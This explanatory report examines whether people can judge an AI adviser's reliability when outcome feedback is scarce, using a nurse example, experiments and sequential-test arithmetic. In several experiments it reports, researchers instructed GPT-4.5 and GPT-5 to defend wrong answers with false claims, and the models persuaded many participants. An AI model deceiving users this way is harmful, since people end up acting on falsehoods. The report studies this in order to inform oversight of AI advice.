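| Cybersecurity | Explains data, summarises incidents, judges emails | Security analyst | About two minutes per email in Microsoft's trial | Soon after a false alarm; after a missed attack, perhaps months later or never |
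| Ship advice | Drafts replies | Technical expert | Up to 24 hours | At a later inspection, or after a failure at sea |
| Aviation | Finds or presents guidance, in trials | Pilot | Seconds to minutes | Usually during the flight |
| Air traffic control | Might draft routine messages | Controller | Seconds to minutes | Within minutes, on radar |
| Emergency dispatch | No tested role | Dispatcher | Seconds to minutes | When the crew arrives, if it reports back |
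| Industrial control rooms | No tested role | Operator | Seconds to hours | Within minutes for a sudden fault, much later for slow damage |
| Military staff work | No tested role | Staff officer | Hours to days | Late, and often unclear |

People in safety-critical work can get fast feedback on one kind of error and little or none on the opposite kind. An analyst who raises a false alarm finds out when the investigation turns up nothing, but one who clears a real threat may hear no more about it. An air traffic controller soon sees when two aircraft come too close but never learns that a diversion was unnecessary. Like the analyst, a nurse who sends a patient home may not find out that the patient was seriously ill.

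### Which medical findings are likely to carry over

The tendency to follow wrong advice is the medical finding most likely to hold in other fields. Trained physicians, professional security analysts and people using the older flight automation described earlier all showed it. The rates found in medicine are less likely to hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

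Average gains should carry over best to desk work that resembles the written medical cases, where someone has already collected the evidence and the person deciding has time to read an answer. Security analysis is often like this, but a cockpit emergency is not. There is little direct evidence on time pressure. In the pathologist experiment described earlier, a countdown did not make harmful switches more common, but the resulting errors seemed larger.

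Outside medicine, a model working alone will not necessarily do better than people using it. Tariq and colleagues tested two models, and people working with either one did better than that model alone. Language models working alone also performed poorly at air traffic control. These findings fit the pooled experiments described earlier, in which people who outperformed the AI on their own tended to do better still with its help.

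Users leaving out facts may be less of a problem in cockpits and security centres, because software can send instrument readings or logs straight to the model. DNV's unread attachments show that important facts can still fail to reach the model.

Training could make a larger difference. Carvell and colleagues describe a five-month course in which trainee controllers complete about 30 graded simulator exercises with an instructor. The instructor could plant a model's mistakes in these exercises and reveal them afterwards. This would give trainees outcome feedback that daily work may not provide. The Lahore physicians' 20-hour course did not protect them from wrong advice, but repeated practice with known answers might work better.

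## Can people learn when to trust the model if they rarely find out whether it was right?

In one set of experiments, people who saw the right answer after each conversation learned to rely less on a language model that kept misleading them. People who never saw the answer followed the model about as often as if it had always been right. The participants were mostly students discussing reasoning puzzles, but the result suggests that when feedback is scarce, users have little idea of when to trust a model. Even plentiful feedback doesn't always help. In another study, physicians saw whether each of 60 invented patients recovered, but they still acted on an AI's labels that these outcomes contradicted.

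### Five conversations with the same adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an adviser's record affects whether people accept its advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students did no better than guessing.

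Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers told the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it disagreed with the participant's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The main measure was how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in this last conversation.

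In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation. On the last question, the adviser persuaded 95% of participants if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. Only the difference between the always-right and never-right advisers was statistically clear on this measure. Participants had learned something from the feedback, but most still followed an adviser that had been wrong all four previous times. They had felt very unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

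The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the right answers. The adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so its record made no measurable difference.

These two experiments took place at different times with different students, so something other than feedback might explain the contrast. To rule this out, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have an adviser that was always right or never right. They also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was harmful.

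Among students who talked with the adviser and got feedback, 67% gave up their right answer when the adviser had always been right before, and 21% did when it had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Experiment | Form of advice | Outcome feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
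| First | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Third | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Fourth | Conversation with GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth | Conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

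The third experiment also shows a drawback of learning from feedback. When the adviser had been right four times and then made its first error, 67% of the students who had seen its record followed the wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Similarly, a nurse who has learned that the model is nearly always right becomes more likely to follow it when it is wrong. It's still reasonable to trust an adviser more after it has proved right, and doing so will usually lead to better decisions.

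### Hints and human advisers

About half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation with the model and instead saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving a reason. Across all groups, conversations changed 42% of answers on the last question and hints changed 17%, so the model's arguments had a large effect beyond that of naming an answer.

The adviser's record also mattered for hints, again only when people got feedback. Jones and colleagues found no clear difference between hints and conversations in how much a good record helped. They suggest that people treat an adviser much like any other signal that has proved reliable or unreliable, and that conversation adds its own persuasive effect. If so, a chatbot's record can affect people before they have built a relationship with it.

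In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked with either GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, or another participant. The researchers told both the model and the human advisers which answer to defend. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback, and none were told whether their adviser was human. Of those who talked with the model, 94% guessed that it was an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as a person's.

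Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record also helped the model much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of people when its four earlier answers had all been right, and 55% when two had been wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is no clear difference.

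Human advisers may have gained little from being right because they often couldn't explain why their answer was right. When they defended a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A person who hears a right answer with a poor explanation may think the adviser was lucky.

### Does trust start high?

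Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models seems to start high, without having to be earned, and to fall when people discover errors. In their fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After four right answers, the model persuaded 90%, a rise that could be due to chance.

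In the second experiment, people who never saw the right answers followed the model about as often as those who had watched it be right four times. This also suggests that people don't wait for proof before trusting a model.

Several features of the experiments probably made this starting level high. The researchers introduced the model as "an advisor", which suggests it is there to help, although they also warned participants that it might be wrong. They didn't pay participants for right answers. The questions had factual answers that most people didn't know, and the model could produce a detailed argument for either side within seconds.

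*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* compares how far people shift their own estimates towards an adviser's. They moved 48% of the way for advisers they thought were good, 32% for those they thought were poor and 37% for those described in neutral terms. The last two figures did not differ clearly, so people treated an unknown adviser much like a poor one. Jones and colleagues' participants, by contrast, treated an unknown language model more like a good adviser.

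In the third experiment, though, students gained trust as well as losing it. Without feedback, the adviser talked 44% of students out of an answer they were sure of. With feedback, that share rose to 67% after four right answers and fell to 21% after four wrong ones, so right answers raised persuasion about as much as wrong answers lowered it. In the second experiment, persuasion was already near 90% without feedback, which left little room for a good record to raise it.

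Part of the rise to 67% may have occurred because feedback also showed every student that they had been wrong on two of the four earlier questions, despite feeling very sure of their answers. That could make anyone more willing to listen to an adviser. The evidence that trust starts near its ceiling is therefore strongest for questions on which people feel unsure, which are often the ones they take to a chatbot.

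### How far the results carry

The experiments without feedback used only psychology students at one American university, and the adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback. All the participants worked on puzzles in one sitting with nothing at stake. A nurse or a traveller may use the same model hundreds of times and care much more about the answer.

The advisers also argued for whichever answer the researchers chose. A model that hasn't been told what to argue might hedge when it is wrong, or correct itself when the user objects. GPT-4.5 occasionally did this despite its instructions, mainly when it had to defend something false. But models in ordinary use are seldom wrong four times in a row, and a less extreme record should be harder to recognise. Four outcomes are few for judging any adviser, and the number needed in principle can be worked out statistically.

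Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the model, though few participants claimed to be advanced. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting it.

### Why people could judge human advisers without feedback

Earlier experiments had found that people can sometimes recognise good advisers without finding out whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues describe one example, from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), in which participants guessed the years of historical events and then saw an adviser's guess, along with a range of possible years.

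Someone who roughly remembers when the US constitution was signed can tell that 1450 is a bad guess and 1778 a fairly good one. An adviser who gives a range of several centuries also shows that they don't know. Puzzles with two options offer no such clues, because an answer is either right or wrong and can't be nearly right. A language model can also invent an explanation that makes a wrong answer sound plausible.

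Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied a subtler clue, how often an adviser agrees with you. Their 46 participants briefly saw two boxes of dots and judged which held more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each presented as a photograph of a person with a recorded voice, and could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

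The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, and Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups. With only 23 people in each, they could have missed a moderate one. The explanation they propose is that people use their own judgement in place of feedback. If h is the share of questions the person gets right alone and m is the share the adviser gets right, then on two-option questions

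agreement rate = h·m + (1 − h)·(1 − m),

provided that their errors are independent. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong.

Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, participants should agree with the better advisers on about 63% of questions and with the worse ones on about 54%. They can use this difference to judge the advisers, and can judge them better by giving more weight to answers they feel sure of. If a participant is certain of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, whereas disagreement over a guess is weak evidence about either of them.

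The formula also shows why this method couldn't work for Jones and colleagues' students. They were right about half of the questions in the first four conversations, because the researchers had picked two confident right answers and two confident wrong ones. When h is 0.5, the agreement rate is 50% whatever the adviser's accuracy. Confidence didn't help either, since the students felt nearly as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. They also had only four conversations to learn from, while Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard each adviser about 100 times.

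Jones and colleagues therefore tested people in a situation where this kind of learning is close to impossible. Real users will often be better placed to learn. A nurse who is right about 90% of common cases would agree on 74% of them with a model that is right 80% of the time, and on 58% with a model that is right 60% of the time. Over many patients, she might notice the difference. On rare infections, where her own judgement may be little better than a guess, she would learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy from how often they agreed.

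### When the user and the model share a mistake

The formula assumes that two people's errors are independent, so agreement can also mislead when they are not. In a second experiment with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung created an adviser that was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time. It agreed especially often when the participant was wrong, so its agreement was a slight sign that the participant had made an error. Another adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60%.

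Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who tended to agree with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Their decisions depended somewhat on accuracy, but more on agreement. With feedback, accuracy strongly affected the ratings, but participants still preferred advisers who tended to agree with them.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports nine experiments in which people chose between advisers. Participants showed clear overall preferences in some experiments and chose nearly equally in others. Individuals often had strong preferences even where the group as a whole had none.

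Pescetelli and Yeung point out that two people working from the same incomplete information are likely to make the same errors. Someone using a language model is often in this position. If the nurse thinks her patient has flu and leaves his stiff neck out of her question, the model may well agree, but its agreement shows little more than that flu fits her description. Giving the model too little information therefore makes the lack of outcome feedback a bigger problem, because the model's agreement is the main clue she could use in place of outcomes, and it becomes less informative.

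Jones and colleagues' participants noticed some falsehoods without any feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when students disagreed with the model, it persuaded 81% of them if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. The difference appeared in conversations but not with hints, so students were presumably reacting to weak arguments. Yet students who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical in the last conversation. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

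### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether people learn when they often see outcomes. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. For each patient, they saw a label, "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to a new drug, and decided whether to give the drug. The screen then immediately showed whether the patient had recovered.

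The labels supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up, and the drug worked equally well for both kinds of patient. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100.

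| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients who got it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients who got it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and thought it worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a drug with no effect worked. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training doesn't seem to have prevented it.

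The physicians' own treatment choices affected the outcomes they saw, which may be one reason those outcomes did not correct the mistaken labels. Given how often they used the working drug, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of "lowly sensitive" ones. A physician who compared the groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare only the patients who got the drug, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

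This can't explain the result for the useless drug, because both groups recovered equally often in that case. But physicians gave that drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. They gave it to only 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients and saw about eight recover. Anyone who counted successes after treatment would have thought that the drug worked, and that it worked best in the group the AI had predicted. In the "highly sensitive" group, only six or seven untreated patients provided evidence against this.

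Vinas and colleagues similarly suggest that physicians first accepted the label by default, then used the drug mainly where they expected it to work, and finally mistook frequent recoveries for an effect of the drug. In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective. That fits the explanation, but physicians who believed in the drug for some other reason would also have given it more often.

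The task was far simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no patient histories and no knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an official-looking classification can be sensible under those conditions. This may excuse the treatment decisions, but it excuses the ratings less, since the physicians had just seen 60 outcomes. The AI also gave only a label, whereas a language model could explain a false classification at length or, if the physician asked, help to check it.

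Feedback on real outcomes has the same flaw whenever it depends on whether people follow the advice. If the nurse refers only the patients the model flags as serious, and seldom hears about the others, more reports from the hospital would make her more confident in the model but no better at spotting serious cases it missed.

### What people learn from immediate feedback

People learned much faster in a task where their choices couldn't distort the evidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied whether people can correct for an AI that misstates its confidence. Their 200 participants saw a short animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had the most, and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated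 confidence related to its accuracy.

After 50 rounds, most people had learned it, even when the AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident:

| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

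By Li and Steyvers's criterion, 44% of participants in the reversed-scale group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People can apparently learn to discount an overconfident adviser more easily than they can learn that higher confidence means the adviser is more likely to be wrong.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Then

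log(v / (1 − v)) = t + s·log(c / (1 − c)),

where t is the person's baseline trust and s is how strongly they respond to stated confidence. Someone with t = 0 and s = 1 takes the AI's figure at face value. If experience lowers t to −1, a stated confidence of 73% counts as only 50%. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the gap between v and what happened, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. In this model, a person who never finds out what happened never changes.

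According to the same model, participants began by assuming the AI was right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. This initial optimism resembles the high starting trust in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Learning was slower when people had to judge one assistant on several kinds of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% on these tasks. Participants answered each question themselves or let the assistant do it, saw the right answer, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

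Participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past cases. After one error, the estimate should fall to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. The average participant would have lowered it to about 67%.

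People also carried their impressions of the model from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of its success was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three to four points higher, although the model's success at one task did little to predict its success at the others. A traveller who has seen a model correct her letters well may therefore trust its train times more than she should.

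The average obscures how unevenly the estimates moved. When the same researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they found that 67.3% of the estimates had not moved at all after feedback, though some people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to adjust the slider. The other estimates moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule requires, but looking only at those makes learning seem better than it was.

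All these participants saw every outcome within seconds. At work, the nurse may learn the outcome for one patient in 20, days later, when she no longer remembers what the model told her. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running record of how often the assistant has been right on each kind of task, but someone has to know the outcomes to compile that record.

### What people say about trust and what they do

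Asking people whether they trust a model is a poor way to find out how often they follow it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the never-right adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them had just adopted its answer. In the second, participants who got no feedback followed the always-right and never-right advisers equally often, but said that the always-right one had made fewer errors (an average rating of 3.0, compared with 4.0).

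Participants may have noticed something wrong but not been confident enough to act on it. Or their ratings may have reflected their earlier choices, since someone who had rejected several of the adviser's claims would naturally say afterwards that it had often been wrong. Participants gave their ratings only after the last conversation, so the experiment can't show what they believed when they decided.

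Even people who knew that the adviser was unreliable misjudged why. In the first experiment, the researchers told an adviser that was never right to mislead people, but the people it advised thought it was about equally likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

The physicians' stated views didn't match their behaviour either. In the experiment with the working drug, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how reliable the AI had been. Those who rated it more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more than the others, and general attitudes to AI made no clear difference. With 105 physicians, the study could have missed a weak relationship but should have detected a strong one.

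Pescetelli and Yeung found a mismatch in the opposite direction. When advisers shared participants' errors and participants got no feedback, their trust ratings did not vary with the advisers' accuracy, but their decisions did slightly. People's behaviour can therefore be better or worse than their stated trust suggests.

Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's estimates of the assistant's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer. The results may differ because Biswas and colleagues asked, shortly before each decision, how likely the assistant's next answer was to be right, whereas Jones and colleagues asked for a general opinion at the end. A clinic that wants to know how its nurses use a model could ask them the more specific question, but it would still have to compare their decisions with patient outcomes to find out how often they follow the model's mistakes.

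## How many known outcomes does it take to recognise an unreliable adviser?

Even someone who weighed every outcome perfectly would need to see about 21 outcomes, on average, to recognise that an adviser is right 80% of the time rather than 95%. A nurse who finds out what happened to one patient in 20 would reach that number after about 430 decisions. She would need about 4,550 decisions to recognise that an adviser is right 97% of the time rather than 99%. These figures assume ideal conditions, and the task is usually harder in real work. Scarce outcome feedback would therefore make unreliable advisers hard to recognise even if people made none of the mistakes described in the previous section.

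### Weighing one outcome at a time

Suppose the nurse knows that the model is right either 95% or 80% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. After each outcome, she can multiply the odds that she has the worse model by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome with the worse model divided by its probability with the better one. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and a right answer multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so it takes about eight right answers to cancel out one wrong one.

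She starts with even odds of having the better or the worse model. If three of the first nine answers turn out wrong, the odds are about 23 to 1 that she has the worse one. If the first four were all wrong, the odds would be 256 to 1, but if all four were right, they would be only about 2 to 1 in favour of the better model. By this standard, Jones and colleagues' students had strong evidence against an adviser that had been wrong four times but little evidence for one that had been right four times.

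*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) turned this reasoning into a formal test. The nurse chooses two limits in advance, say 20 to 1 in either direction, updates the odds after each outcome, and stops when they reach a limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer outcomes on average.

The average number of outcomes is easiest to work out with logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the model is in fact the worse one, each outcome adds on average

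0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) = −0.137 + 0.277 = 0.140

to the log odds. Odds of 20 to 1 are ln 20, or about 3.00, on this scale, and 3.00/0.140 is about 21. The same method gives the other figures:

| Possible accuracies | True accuracy | Known outcomes to reach 20 to 1 | Decisions, if one in 20 has a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 80% | 80% | 21 | 430 |
| 95% or 80% | 95% | 32 | 640 |
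| 99% or 97% | 97% | 228 | 4,550 |
| 99% or 97% | 99% | 325 | 6,500 |

If the nurse asks the model about ten patients a day, she needs about two months to reach 430 decisions and nearly two years to reach 4,550. The second comparison matters in safety-critical work because a model that is wrong 3% of the time makes three times as many errors as one that is wrong 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the odds stop at exactly 20 to 1 against the model. In practice they can pass that limit only after a wrong answer, which quadruples them, so they usually end well beyond it. For the first row, the true average is therefore somewhere between 21 and 31 outcomes. The number needed also depends heavily on luck, since about one in nine models with 80% accuracy would get its first ten known cases right.

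Starting at even odds is also an optimistic assumption, since people seem to trust language models from the start. If the nurse begins 20 to 1 confident that she has the better model, she needs about 43 outcomes, from about 860 decisions, to become 20 to 1 confident that she doesn't. Her initial confidence may be reasonable if it comes from good evidence, but it still makes a bad model harder to recognise.

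### What a clean record can show

A model may also have made no known errors. If its error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the largest error rate consistent with n error-free cases at the usual 95% confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

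After 300 cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. The rate could still be that high, because a model that is wrong 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without an error about once in 20 tries. If the nurse learns one outcome in 20, she needs about 6,000 decisions to collect 300 outcomes. The rule is impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take roughly three billion runs without a failure.

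A clean record is also weak evidence of which of two low error rates is the true one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for safety tests that try to provoke harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts, the odds that its rate of harm is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to halve the odds.

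When nobody has seen an error yet, prior knowledge can matter as much as the adviser's record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using such knowledge openly, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. The nurse's prior knowledge might include how a similar model performed in a similar clinic.

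### When only some decisions have a known outcome

So far, the cases with known outcomes have been a random sample, but in practice the outcomes people see often depend on what they decided. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem while advising a small lender. He could check the AI's predictions of default for loans that a loan officer had approved, but when the officer had refused a loan the AI would have granted, there was no repayment to check.

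The nurse has this problem if the hospital tells her about the patients she refers but nobody tells her about those she sends home. Suppose 50 of her next 1,000 patients are seriously ill. On one model's advice, she refers 40 of them and 40 people who turn out to be fine. On another's, she refers 25 of them and 25 people who turn out to be fine. The hospital reports in both cases that half of her referrals were necessary, but she sends home ten seriously ill patients on the first model's advice and 25 on the second's.

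More reports of this kind would not help her, because each is equally likely under both models, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The second model prompts fewer referrals, but she can't tell whether it is missing ill patients or fewer of her patients are ill.

When outcomes are known only for selected cases, even a useless pattern can look informative. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models, none of them language models, to read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The training data came from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance, among untested patients.

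Schubert and colleagues attribute the drop to doctors also testing some people with normal-looking ECGs because of worrying symptoms. A normal-looking ECG can therefore be a sign of disease among tested patients, though not among everyone else. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had to substitute later heart problems and deaths for the missing diagnoses. But models trained only on conditions that show up clearly on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, so the substitution is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

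Randomisation can partly make up for missing outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes showing the AI's advice to decision-makers in a random selection of cases. If nurses saw the model's advice for a random half of their patients, both halves should contain about the same share of seriously ill people. Suppose the hospital then finds 40 such people per 1,000 patients in the advised half and 30 per 1,000 in the other. It can infer that the advice prevented about ten misses per 1,000 patients, without following up those who were sent home.

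This comparison doesn't show how many people the nurses still missed. As D'Amour explains, the data give only a range for the model working alone, which depends on how often the model would have made a decision with a visible outcome in cases where the person did not.

### Late and unclear outcomes

Outcomes may also arrive late or be hard to interpret. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the true outcomes needed to check a medical model are often delayed, costly or unavailable. A late outcome is just as informative, but the nurse keeps using the model while she waits. At ten patients a day, a delay of four working weeks means she makes 200 more decisions before she recognises a bad model.

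Unclear outcomes are a bigger problem, because a patient may recover although the advice was wrong, or get worse although it was right. Suppose one report in ten misleads the nurse about whether the model was right. The better model then appears to be right 86% of the time and the worse one 74%. If she allows for this error rate, she needs about 60 outcomes instead of 21, which takes about 1,200 decisions to collect.

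If she treats every report as accurate, she can reach the wrong conclusion, and more feedback would only make her more confident in it. If the better model seems to be right 86% of the time, its record fits an accuracy of 80% better than one of 95%. After about 65 outcomes, on average, she would put the odds at 20 to 1 that the better model was the worse one.

### Errors that cluster in rare cases

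A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small language models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one juggling-ball problem, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The models repeated many of these errors when they tried again, so asking the same question several times would not reliably reveal the errors.

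Suppose the nurse's model is right 98% of the time on common complaints but only half the time on rare infections, which make up one case in 20. Its overall accuracy is then 95.6%, so she would probably conclude that it was the better model. To find the weakness, she would have to keep a separate record for rare infections. Telling 50% accuracy from 95% takes only about four known outcomes, but she learns the outcome of a rare infection about once in 400 decisions, so she would need around 1,450 decisions unless she used test cases with known answers.

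Clustering also breaks the assumption that cases are independent. If ten patients in one outbreak have the same symptoms and the model makes the same mistake about all of them, the nurse has learned about only one weakness. Counting the mistakes separately would multiply the odds against the model by four for each of the ten patients. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

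### When the model changes before the record is long enough

A track record applies to only one version of a model. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of each of four families of small, openly available models on tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Successive generations were at most nine months apart. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. In nine months, at ten patients a day, the nurse could tell 80% accuracy from 95%, but not 97% from 99%.

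An update that raises average accuracy can still break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these failures "negative flips". On one set of programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions. No warning sign they tested was best at predicting these failures for every task and update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the earlier correct judgements about whether documents answer a search query.

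Most of these tests used small models, and larger ones may change less. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models mark essays, and included several versions of Anthropic's Claude. All five updates it examined changed how severely the models marked, and not always in the same direction.

The nurse can still use her record after an update, but she should trust it less. If she was 20 to 1 confident that she had the better model, and thinks the update had a 10% chance of turning it into the worse one, her odds should fall to 6 to 1. She can adjust them only if she knows about the update, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers sometimes change a model without changing the address that other software uses to reach it.

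### What pooled records can and cannot repair

Clinics could shorten the wait by combining their records. If 100 nurses each ask about ten patients a day and learn the outcome for one in 20, they collect 50 outcomes a day. At that rate, they could expect to tell 97% accuracy from 99% within five working days. Health services already have large enough sets of records for some kinds of care. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011) applied a version of Wald's test, adjusted for how ill patients were, to 23,020 past heart operations in Massachusetts.

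Pooling also helps with rare cases and frequent updates, provided that each record includes the type of case and the version of the model. It doesn't help with selective labels. If every clinic learns the outcomes only of patients it refers, the pooled records will omit the outcomes of patients whom the nurses wrongly sent home, however many clinics contribute.

An average over many users may also be wrong for any one of them. Zhao argues that a model's reliability depends on who uses it and for what, and cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind and the rest were of the second, the model would be right about 87% of the time, compared with about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

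One compromise is partial pooling, which combines a clinic's own results with the average for all clinics and gives the clinic's results more weight as they accumulate. Suppose the model got seven of ten cases right at one clinic, and the average for all clinics is 90%. If the average is given the same weight as 40 cases, the clinic's estimate is (7 + 36)/50, or 86%. This protects the clinic from reading too much into ten cases. But if the model is less accurate for this clinic's patients, the estimate will stay too high until the clinic has many more outcomes.

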